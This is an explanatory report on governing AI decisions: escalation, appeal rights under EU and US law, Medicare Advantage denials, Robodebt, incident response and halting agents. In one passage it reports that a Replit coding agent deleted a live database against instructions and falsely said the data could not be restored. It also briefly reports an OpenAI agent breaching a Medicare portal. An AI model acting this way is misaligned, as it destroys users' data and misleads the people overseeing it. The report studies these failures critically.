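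When an automated session has no user to ask, the blocked action doesn't run, but Anthropic explains that the agent continues with the rest of its work. Cyber Sierra, a compliance software company in IMDA's case studies, is stricter with an agent that fills in security questionnaires. If an answer fails automatic quality checks after three attempts, the system ends that run. Continuing makes more sense unless later steps depend on the failed one, in which case stopping is safer.

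Users can also set their own triggers. If a programmer tells Claude Code not to publish code until she has reviewed it, the classifier treats this as a reason to block publication. But in a long session, the software may shorten the earlier conversation and lose her instruction. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a permission rule, which can require approval for a particular action even in auto mode.

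### Who receives the escalation

The right recipient for an escalation depends on what needs to be decided. A claims specialist can settle a single claim but usually can't change a model that keeps producing the same error. Repeated errors should go to the model's owner, who should have the power to suspend the model. If an insurer wants to raise its AI agent's payment limit from £500 to £5,000, a risk team or committee should examine the proposal, because the change would affect thousands of later payments.

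IMDA describes how PwC Singapore divides responsibility for an AI system that drafts sections of internal reports. A named owner is responsible for ensuring that the use is appropriate and has enough human oversight. A technology risk team advises on controls, and the developers monitor the system and manage changes. Employees who use a draft must check and approve it. Under this division, an employee who finds a factual error can correct it, but should take doubts about whether the system should be doing this work to the owner.

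The drug company MSD uses a committee-style route for whole systems. It ranks agents on five levels, based on factors such as their permissions, access to data and human oversight. IMDA reports that lower-level agents get a light review, mid-level agents get an impact assessment, and higher-level agents get an enterprise architecture review, with testing where appropriate. This keeps simple tools out of the slowest process. The companies supplied these case studies themselves, and none reports how many errors its procedure catches.

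A committee is a poor choice for urgent cases. If an insurer's AI agent sends forty payments to one account in an hour, the alarm should go to an employee on duty who can cut off the agent's access immediately. The employee can then tell the model's owner, and the insurer can decide whether it must report an incident to the authorities. EY's poll of technology executives found that many firms don't give their governance leaders this power to cut off access on important projects.

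## Can people affected by a wrong AI decision get it corrected?

People who appeal often win, but few appeal. In the most complete US data on health insurance, patients or their doctors appealed roughly one denial in nine, and insurers reversed four-fifths of those. Nobody knows how many of the other denials were wrong. New laws in Europe and the United States give people better explanations and more chances of a human review, but someone still has to notice the error and object.

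### The six steps of an appeal

The customer with the burst pipe can get her wrongly refused claim paid only if six things go right:

1. **Notice:** The insurer tells her that AI helped to decide her claim. Otherwise she may assume that an expert read her invoice and found something wrong with it.
2. **A usable explanation:** "The invoice is dated 4 March, before your policy began" lets her see the mistake. "Your claim does not meet our criteria" does not.
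3. **A channel:** She needs a way to object and to send evidence. An online form with nowhere to attach the plumber's statement would stop her here.
4. **A reviewer who can reverse the decision:** The reviewer needs authority and the original invoice. Someone who sees only the date the model extracted will probably uphold the refusal, as the claims specialist did.
5. **A deadline:** Without one, the insurer can leave the appeal in a queue while she lives with a ruined kitchen. For a patient who needs treatment this week, a favourable answer next month may be useless.
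6. **A remedy:** The insurer pays the claim and undoes any other damage. If it has also marked her as a suspected fraudster, paying her won't help when she next applies for a policy.

An appeal succeeds only if all six steps work, so small failures add up. If each step works for 90 per cent of wrongly refused customers, independently of the others, 53 per cent get a correction. At 80 per cent per step, only 26 per cent do. An insurer could hire excellent reviewers and still correct few additional refusals if most customers have already given up after reading a confusing letter.

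### What the law provides

Four sets of rules cover parts of this process:

| Rules | Do they apply if a person makes the final decision? | Right to a human review? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | Usually not, if that person's involvement is genuine | Yes, in most permitted cases | 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, for listed high-risk systems | No, only an explanation | In practice, December 2027 |
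| California regulations | Not if that person properly analyses the AI's output | Yes, or a right to opt out, with exceptions | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado Act | Yes, if the AI materially influences the decision | Yes, where "commercially reasonable" | 1 January 2027, unless a court delays it |

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to make fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing credit, only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

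This right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. EU data protection authorities say in their guidance that token human involvement doesn't exempt a decision, and that the person involved must have the authority and competence to change it. But a rejected applicant can't easily find out how carefully the employee who signed her refusal considered it.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the bank had made the decision. The ruling closed a gap that could have left applicants without an explanation, since the agency could say it had decided nothing and the bank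 couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

In February 2025, the court's ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria addressed what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to know which of her data the system had used and how, in terms she could understand. A complex formula would not be enough. One acceptable method is to explain how different data would have changed the result. If the credit agency claims that the details are a trade secret, it must give them to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

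Such an explanation could have solved the insurance customer's problem at once. If the insurer had told her in the letter that it would have paid had the invoice been dated after 1 April, she would have checked the invoice and seen that it was.

The rules on automated decisions may become looser. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR to clarify that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the UK version of that article with rules that permit more automated decisions but keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the result.

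Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision, whether or not the decision was fully automated. The decision must significantly affect her, and she must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, but not home insurance. It is only a right to an explanation, so she needs another law to get the decision changed.

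### California and Colorado

California approved its final regulations in September 2025, and their duties on automated decisions begin on 1 January 2027 (California Privacy Protection Agency, *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*). A business must tell people before it uses automated decision-making technology and explain how they can opt out (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

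A business can avoid offering the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision, according to the National Law Review. People judged by a tool that only assesses their ability to do a job may get neither the opt-out nor an appeal, if the tool works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The rules also don't cover insurance or smaller businesses.

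These rules apply only when the technology replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if an employee understands the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. An applicant can therefore lose her right to a second opinion even if the employee, despite being careful, gets the decision wrong. Article 22 of the GDPR has much the same effect. The clerk who checked the insurance customer's refusal had her file and could have passed it on, so if the check was genuine, the customer would probably have had no right to a further review under either law.

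The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) avoids this problem by covering any automated output that is more than a minor factor in an important decision and affects its outcome, even if a person makes the final decision. The law applies to insurance claims, among other decisions, and replaces a broader 2024 AI law that never took effect. After an adverse decision, the organisation has 30 days to describe in plain language what it decided and what part the technology played. The person can then correct false data and ask for "meaningful human review".

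The Act defines that review unusually well. The reviewer must have training, the authority to override the decision and enough information to understand the system's output and its limits. They must also consider the relevant primary evidence available and not default to the system's answer. The specialist in the burst-pipe case would have failed this test by looking only at the extracted date, and the employee who opened the invoice would have passed.

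Other parts of the Act are weaker. An organisation must provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the Act doesn't define. The section on reviews also sets no deadline for finishing one. People can correct facts but not scores or predictions. The insurance customer, for example, could correct the date but not a fraud score the model calculated from it.

The Act lets her request and correct her personal data, but it doesn't expressly require the insurer to say which item led to the refusal. She might have to find the wrong date herself, and she might not learn that it was the problem. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, raised this kind of objection in *Making review rights usable*, a comment published by Contestability, and asked the state to require reasons specific to each decision and records of what the reviewer considered.

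The attorney general has to settle some of these details in rules due by 1 January 2027, the day the Act takes effect. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, wants at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. In its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), it objects that the state has promised only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" and has not defined them. Businesses do need time to train reviewers, but if the state keeps to that policy, a firm that carelessly ignores requests for review may face no penalty at first.

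Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, so a person whose request gets no answer can't sue under the Colorado Act. Under the GDPR, that person can complain to a regulator, go to court and claim compensation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that a pending legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI might delay the Colorado Act's start.

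### Denials of care in Medicare Advantage

Some of the best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide US public health coverage, mainly to people over 65. The insurers require prior authorisation for some treatments, meaning that they must agree to pay before the patient receives care. The figures cover all denials because insurers don't report which ones involved AI, so they don't measure how accurate AI is.

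*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, found that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, or 7.7 per cent. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of these denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the denials that were appealed.

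It is tempting to conclude that four in five denials were wrong. But the overturn rate covers only the denials that someone appealed. Out of every 1,000 denials, 115 led to an appeal and insurers reversed 93. The known wrong share of all denials is therefore 9.3 per cent, if every reversal counts as an error. The true share depends on the 885 denials that nobody appealed:

| If this share of unappealed denials was wrong | Wrong denials per 1,000 | True share wrong |
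|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93 | 9% |
| 10% | 182 | 18% |
| 40% | 447 | 45% |
| 81% | 807 | 81% |

The overturn rate equals the error rate only in the last row, where unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones. In practice, they were probably wrong less often, because doctors have more reason to spend time on an appeal they expect to win. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can, so some unappealed denials were probably wrong too.

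Even the 9.3 per cent is uncertain. KFF points out that an insurer may reverse a denial because the doctor later supplied a document missing from the original request. If that explained a third of the reversals, the insurers would have been wrong, on the evidence they had, in only 62 of the 1,000 cases, although patients would have had to wait for treatment in all 93.

The design of the appeal also affects the overturn rate. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67 per cent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47 per cent in privately managed Medicaid plans (public coverage for people on low incomes) and 43 per cent in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. In Medicare Advantage, but not in the other two programmes, a case automatically goes to an independent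 reviewer if the insurer upholds its own denial. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that this encourages insurers to examine the first appeal more closely.

The apparent fall in Medicare Advantage's reversal rate from 81 to 67 per cent may not be real. The newer figure covers only large insurers and non-urgent requests, and KFF weighted each insurer by its number of members, not its number of appeals. Suppose two insurers have the same number of members, and one reverses 90 per cent of 900 appealed denials while the other reverses 40 per cent of 100. Together they reverse 85 per cent, but weighting by members gives 65 per cent. Insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received for 2025, so nobody can repeat the calculation per 1,000 denials for that year.

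A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they approve or deny using technology such as AI. That would help researchers compare denial rates with and without such technology, but it would not show how often appeals reverse each kind of denial.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

In 2023, the families of two deceased members sued UnitedHealth Group, one of the two largest Medicare Advantage insurers, alleging that it used an AI tool to override doctors and wrongly deny care. The tool, nH Predict, estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. Its developer, naviHealth, is part of UnitedHealth's Optum business. An Optum spokesperson told Becker's that the tool is only a guide and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial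 case*).

InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes an investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported that managers set a goal of keeping patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1 per cent of the length the tool projected, or about five hours for a 20-day stay. If the goal applied to individual patients, employees would have had little room to depart from the tool's estimate, whatever their formal authority.

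The families' original complaint also confused overturn rates with error rates. It alleged that the tool had a 90 per cent error rate because patients won over 90 per cent of appeals. It also alleged that only about 0.2 per cent of members appealed. On those figures, 1,000 denials would produce two appeals and roughly two reversals. Such a low appeal rate would be strong evidence that the appeals process failed to reach most patients, but the reversals would be very weak evidence about whether the other 998 denials were wrong.

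No court has yet decided whether nH Predict caused wrongful denials. In February 2025 a federal judge let some of the claims proceed (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents, granting six of the families' seven categories of request at least in part (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*).

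The families want to represent other members too, but by August 2026 the court had not decided whether they could. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had given them until 14 September to submit expert evidence on that question. In *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed on 17 August, they opposed UnitedHealth's late attempt to add a defence based on the "filed rate" rule. This rule can prevent courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price regulators have approved. Almost three years after the families sued, the two sides were still arguing over preliminary questions, so any remedy will come too late for patients who needed care in 2023.

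### Appeals against online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users of large online platforms most of the six steps. A platform that removes a post must give its reasons and disclose whether it used automated means. It must let users complain free of charge for at least six months, and it can't leave the decision on a complaint to software alone. Users can then go to an independent dispute body, although its decisions don't bind the platform.

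According to figures the European Commission published in early 2026, users had contested about 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems since 2024, and the platforms had reversed about 50 million, or 30 per cent. These figures include decisions made by people as well as by AI.

Overturn rates depend partly on how easy it is to complain, so a rate of 30 per cent doesn't mean that platforms are more accurate than health insurers. Objecting on a platform may take a few taps, so people with weak cases have little reason not to try. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 200 of them wrongly, and its reviewers judge every complaint correctly. If complaining is easy, 300 users might complain, 100 of them with good reason, and the overturn rate would be 33 per cent. If it is difficult, perhaps only 60 would complain, 50 of them with good reason, and the rate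 would be 83 per cent. In both cases, 20 per cent of the removals are wrong, but the easier system corrects twice as many mistakes.

The Act also requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. These figures could be more useful than overturn rates if platforms calculated them from random samples of all their decisions.

### Robodebt

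Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how people can win individual appeals while the same error continues on a large scale. From 2015 to 2019, the government used a simple automated calculation, not machine learning, to demand repayment of welfare benefits. The system divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported while receiving benefits.

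Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging her earnings over the year would give her an income of A$500 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$100, the system would calculate a debt of A$200 for each of those 13 fortnights, or A$2,600 in total, even though she owed nothing.

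The scheme put the burden of proof on the people it accused. They had to find payslips or bank statements that were sometimes years old, and if they didn't respond, the system used the average. Previously, officials had often checked with employers before claiming that someone owed money.

Some people appealed and won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. But the tribunal's decisions at this level were private and applied only to the person who had appealed. The department did not appeal its losses to the next level, where the reasoning would have become public, and it continued to use the same calculation for everyone else.

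Test cases in the Federal Court ended this. When Madeleine Masterton sued in early 2019 with legal aid lawyers, the department dropped her debt, which left the court with little to decide. The lawyers then brought a second case for Deanna Amato, who kept challenging the method after the department recalculated her debt to almost nothing. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised the government that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt. In November the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded Amato's case. Government lawyers had raised doubts about the method as early as 2014.

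In 2021, Australia's Federal Court approved a class-action settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had agreed to refund the roughly A$751 million it collected, and it paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

Carney correctly identified the error in 2017 but had no power to stop the calculation for anyone else, so better reviewers alone would not have prevented this. A tribunal or internal reviewer who finds a fault in the method, not just in one file, needs a way to suspend the other decisions made with that method.

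### Who should have to find the errors

Appeals are still a valuable source of information about errors, and they cost the organisation little to collect. People who object supply evidence, such as the plumber's statement, and may notice problems that no engineer thought to test for. If an insurer records why it reversed each decision, ten reversals marked "date format" in one month should prompt it to check the model.

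One objection to relying on appeals is that it makes the people harmed do the organisation's quality control, unpaid and at a bad time in their lives. A patient recovering from a stroke has to gather medical records, and a person who has just lost her job has to find old payslips. People with money, good English or a persistent doctor will probably find appealing easier, so the organisation may mainly correct the errors that affect them. It will also hear almost nothing about errors in people's favour, since a customer whose invalid claim was paid has no reason to complain.

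The objection is a convincing reason not to rely on appeals alone, but it is not a reason to do without them. An organisation can reduce the burden by checking a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. Suppose an insurer with the same appeal figures as Medicare Advantage rechecks 400 unappealed refusals and finds that 60 were wrong, or 15 per cent, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. Applied to the 885 unappealed refusals in every 1,000, that rate suggests about 133 errors in addition to the 93 already reversed. The insurer's overall error rate would then be about 23 per cent, compared with reversal rates of 81 per cent for appealed refusals and 9 per cent for all refusals. Most of the people it wrongly refused would never have appealed. If many of these errors have the same cause, the insurer can search for other affected customers and pay them without waiting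 for them to complain.

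## What happens after an AI system has gone wrong?

Most organisations say they can stop a faulty AI agent, but few have tested a plan for dealing with its failures. Undoing the damage is usually harder than stopping the agent, because its mistakes affect bank accounts, inboxes and other software. Survey estimates of how often such incidents happen vary widely, mainly because the respondents and questions differ.

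### Eighty duplicate payments

Suppose the home insurer's agent has to pay 4,000 small claims over a stormy weekend. On Friday, an engineer shortens the time the agent waits for the bank to confirm a payment. Some confirmations arrive late because the bank is busy, so the agent treats those payments as failed and sends them again. It pays 80 customers twice, at an average of £350 each, which costs the insurer £28,000.

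The insurer first has to detect the mistake. Every payment is below the £500 limit and no account receives more than two, so the payments trigger neither the limit nor the alarm for repeated payments. On Monday morning an accountant notices that the bank statement shows 4,080 payments for 4,000 claims.

She calls the employee on duty, who stops the agent. Some payments are still waiting in the bank's queue, and he has to cancel those separately. Clerks begin paying urgent claims by hand so that customers with leaking roofs don't have to wait.

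The insurer also withdraws the agent's access to the payment system and to email, because a scheduled task could restart the paused agent that night, or another program could be using the same password. The insurer copies the agent's logs before anyone can overwrite them.

Restoring the earlier state is slower. Loading Friday's backup of the claims database would delete every genuine claim from the weekend, so staff instead compare the claims, the agent's log and the bank statement to identify the 80 duplicates. They then correct those entries and ask for the money back.

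The insurer must notify the customers and make clear that the mistake was its own. If the agent had instead emailed claim files to the wrong people, the insurer would normally have had 72 hours to tell the data protection regulator.

Investigators then find two causes. The agent didn't wait long enough, and the payment system accepted a second payment for the same claim without a warning. Going back to the old waiting time would fix only the first problem, so the insurer also changes the payment system to hold any second payment on a claim until a person approves it.

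Finally, engineers test the change by replaying the weekend in a copy of the system, with the same late confirmations. A short live trial could miss a remaining fault. The agent duplicated 1 payment in 50, so a trial of 50 payments would have a 36 per cent chance of showing no duplicates. With 150 payments the chance falls to 5 per cent, but only if the bank is as busy as it was that weekend.

People may disagree about the cause of an AI incident. Stanford HAI describes how Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, shortly after an update that relaxed its safety filters. xAI removed the posts, temporarily suspended Grok's text replies and issued a statement. The company treated the incident as a failure of content controls, while critics blamed its decision to weaken them. xAI's explanation implies that it needed a better filter, but if the critics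 were right, it also needed a rule on who may approve such an update.

### Why an agent's actions are hard to undo

Much of what an agent does takes effect outside the firm. The insurer can correct its own database, but it needs 80 customers to return the money, and some will have spent it. xAI couldn't fully take back Grok's posts either, because screenshots had spread across the platform within hours.

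Errors are harder to correct once they spread to linked systems. The duplicate payments may have entered the insurer's accounts and its fraud model, which could treat two payments on one claim as a sign of fraud. Correcting the payment record would not remove that suspicion from the customer's file. A model that only scores claims can also leave errors in other systems, but an agent may update a database, send money, email the customer and close the file before anyone checks its work.

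Incomplete logs can make it impossible to identify the damage. Suppose an insurer's log records only that its AI agent paid £350 on a claim at 14:05 and again at 14:07. The second payment could be a duplicate, or it could be for the customer's hotel bill. To tell which, the insurer needs a record of why the agent made each payment, including whether it received confirmation of the first.

Damage is much easier to reverse when it stays inside a single system, as a case from July 2025 shows. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a network for software founders, was building an application with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. By his account, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it not to make any changes. The agent also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but Replit's rollback function worked when he tried it.

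Lemkin recovered the data because an earlier version still existed and he didn't rely on the agent's description of the damage. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would automatically separate customers' test databases from their live ones. Separating the databases was a better remedy than a more strongly worded instruction, because the agent had already acted against an instruction.

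Firms can also make some outside actions easier to reverse. If the insurer held each payment for an hour before releasing it, staff could cancel any mistake they noticed within that hour. The delay wouldn't have helped with the 80 duplicates, which nobody noticed until Monday.

### How prepared firms are

In a Grant Thornton survey of 950 senior leaders in February and March 2026, only one in five said their firm had tested a plan for AI failures, according to Axios' *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* (2026). Insurance Business reports that many companies have incident plans but haven't adapted them to problems such as drift, invented facts or biased output. An ordinary IT plan often starts when a system crashes or an intruder gets in, but an AI agent that pays claims twice appears to be working normally, so staff may not think to start the plan.

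Far more firms have a procedure for AI failures than have tested one. In EY's 2025 survey, 80 per cent of respondents said they had an escalation procedure for an agent that behaves unexpectedly, according to Outsourcing Today's *EY*.

Survey results also differ on how quickly firms can stop a system. In EY's survey with Oxford Economics, 65 per cent of leaders said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately. ISACA, a professional association that trains and certifies IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people in such jobs. In its *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* (2026), 56 per cent didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, 32 per cent believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7 per cent said they would need longer.

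People who don't know how long it would take to stop an AI system may still be able to stop it. Of the 39 per cent who gave a time, about four in five said an hour or less. Some of those who didn't give a time may be auditors who would never operate the stop control. But IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* reports that 39 per cent of respondents in the same poll didn't know whether their organisation had a documented shutdown process. If one of them notices a fault at night, the agent keeps running while they look for someone who knows.

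ISACA argues that a firm should be able to answer who can halt an AI-enabled process, under what conditions and how fast. Many firms have not settled who can halt it. IBM (2026), which sells AI governance software, surveyed executives in Europe and the Middle East and found that 98 per cent had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. They agreed much less on who is responsible when an agent causes harm. The most common answer, the chief information or technology officer, got only 17 per cent. A board can be responsible for AI risk in general, but it can't be on call to halt a system.

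There is some evidence that better controls stop more mistakes in time, though not all of them. Among organisations that had seen an agent take an incorrect action, EconoTimes reports that 77 per cent of those with what EY calls the full chain of control said they had prevented every such action from taking effect, compared with 62 per cent of the rest. At most about 105 organisations had the full chain, so the 15-point difference has a margin of error of at least 8 points. The true benefit could be larger, since organisations with poor monitoring may have missed some mistakes.

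### What 38 firms can show

Firms seem to have become less satisfied with how they respond to AI incidents. In the survey by McKinsey and Stanford HAI, 67 per cent of firms that had incidents rated their response "excellent" or "good" in the first round, but only 42 per cent did in the second. McKinsey concludes that firms' ability to respond is not keeping pace with the growing complexity of their systems.

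These percentages come from very few firms. About 8 per cent of roughly 500 organisations reported an incident, which suggests a total of around 40. A total of 38 fits all the published ratings from the second round:

| Rating of the response | Published share | Firms out of 38 | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 18% | 7 | 18.4% |
| Good | 24% | 9 | 23.7% |
| Satisfactory | 32% | 12 | 31.6% |
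| Needs improvement | 21% | 8 | 21.1% |
| Insufficient | 5% | 2 | 5.3% |

A total of 38 firms also fits the answers on how many incidents each firm had. Counts of 11, 19, 5 and 3 firms give the published 29, 50, 13 and 8 per cent. No other total between 30 and 60 fits all nine percentages. This total is inferred, not published, and assumes that the same firms answered both questions and that their answers were not weighted. By the same method, the first-round percentages fit 64 firms.

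The share of firms that rated their response "excellent" or "good" would then have fallen from 43 out of 64 to 16 out of 38. If both groups were random samples, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall would be about 6 to 45 percentage points. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the whole fall, but its true size is very uncertain. The fall would disappear if ten of the twelve executives who chose "satisfactory" had chosen "good" instead.

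McKinsey also writes that almost 60 per cent of these respondents had "satisfactory or negative views" of their firm's response. More than half of that group chose "satisfactory", which is hardly negative. Based on the inferred counts, the number of firms with a negative rating rose from 9 to 10.

A different mix of firms or stricter scoring by executives could also explain part of the decline. The ratings don't show that firms have become worse at handling incidents, but they are a reason to repeat the question in a larger survey.

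### Why incident rates range from 8 to 99 per cent

Surveys of AI incidents give extremely different results:

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, December 2025 to January 2026 | About 500 organisations in several regions | An AI incident | 8% |
| EY, September 2026 | 202 AI decision-makers at large US public companies | An AI incident with material negative effects | 36% |
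| IBM, September 2026 | 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees | An AI-related incident that reached the board or top executives in the past year | 80% |
| EY and Oxford Economics, December 2026 | 1,754 business and government leaders | An agent problem or near miss that needed intervention in the past 12 months | 99% |

McKinsey's 8 per cent and EY's 36 per cent could both be accurate. EY surveyed only very large companies, which probably run more AI systems than the average firm in McKinsey's sample. If each system has a 1 per cent chance of causing an incident in a year, a firm with 8 systems has an 8 per cent chance of at least one, and a firm with 45 has a 36 per cent chance.

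The time period may also matter. Neely describes EY's figure as the share of companies that have "already absorbed" a harmful incident, which could include incidents from earlier years. A firm with an 8 per cent risk each year would have a 34 per cent chance of at least one incident over five years. EY's survey also took place about eight months later, when more firms were using agents.

The definitions also differ. An executive might not count a failed product launch or a week of lost sales as an incident under the OECD's definition, which Stanford HAI's charts use, but could easily describe either as a material negative effect.

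IBM's question was much broader. Its examples of incidents include agent failures, data exposures and errors in AI-driven decisions. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, points out that the results are executives' reports, not an independent audit of failures. EY's figure of 99 per cent covers an even broader range of events because it includes near misses, and EY did not assess how severe they were.

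In IBM's survey, 40 per cent of the organisations with an incident that reached senior leaders changed an AI governance policy or framework in response. These were about a third of all the organisations surveyed. The others may have responded in other ways. The home insurer, for example, could fix its duplicate payments by changing the payment system, without rewriting its governance policy. A policy change is more important when the incident shows that nobody had the authority to stop the agent.

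### What incident databases count

The AI Incident Database, an open collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. That is a rise of 55 per cent, while the share of firms reporting incidents in McKinsey's survey stayed at 8 per cent.

The database's count depends on reporting as well as harm. Human editors review submissions from journalists and others, so it includes only incidents that someone has noticed and submitted. Stanford HAI notes that the coverage favours English-language media and highly visible cases. The recorded total could rise from 233 to 362 even if the number of incidents stayed the same. If 10,000 happened each year, the share recorded would have to grow from about 2.3 to 3.6 per cent. More AI use, more harm per use and more press attention could all have contributed to the rise,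 and the count can't separate their effects.

Many recorded incidents also have little to do with how well an organisation governs its own AI. Two of Stanford HAI's three examples from 2025 are scams, one using deepfake videos of a Chinese actor and the other using fake copies of a retailer's website. Better controls at the retailer wouldn't have stopped criminals from copying its site. By contrast, a firm that quietly corrects 80 duplicate payments will probably never appear in the database.

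The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor finds many more cases because it collects them automatically from news in several languages. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026. However, automatic collection can also turn general news coverage of AI risk into entries. For example, the OECD's entry *European Companies Face AI Governance Gaps Amid Rapid Adoption* (2026) covers news of ISACA's poll rather than the failure of a particular system. This entry may not be part of the incident total, since the monitor also covers hazards.

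### Telling the authorities

An organisation that knows about an incident may still be slow to tell those affected. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an article in the Australian technology magazine Information Age, reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026 and that the government was not told until September. For at least two months, the government could not run its own investigation or warn anyone about the breach. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

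In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI later described a much faster way to stop its systems, using a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An agent that makes a payment every second would make 35 more payments in that time, but 3,600 if the stop took an hour. However, the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order, and a halt system can't shorten the time it takes to notice a problem, reverse what the agent has already done or inform a government.

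Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets deadlines for informing the authorities. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the regulator in the country where it happened. A serious incident is one in which the system directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights;
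- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report the incident as soon as it establishes that the AI system caused it, or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The report is normally due within 15 days of the provider, or the organisation using the system, becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A provider that doesn't yet know all the facts can send an incomplete report first. In practice the duty will begin with the Act's other high-risk duties, from December 2027.

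Suppose an employer discovers that its recruitment software has been ranking women below equally qualified men. The employer must immediately inform the software's provider and then the regulator. The provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. But until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The employer can still stop using the software at once, and the provider can work on a repair in a separate copy.

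These reports could eventually give regulators better information than newspapers do, because they would include incidents that no journalist had heard about. They would still leave out near misses and most failures at the home insurer, whose systems are probably not high-risk under the Act. The 15-day limit starts only when someone becomes aware of the incident. The Act separately requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, but if neither the provider nor the employer compares the rankings of men and women, the software could discriminate for years without the deadline starting to run.
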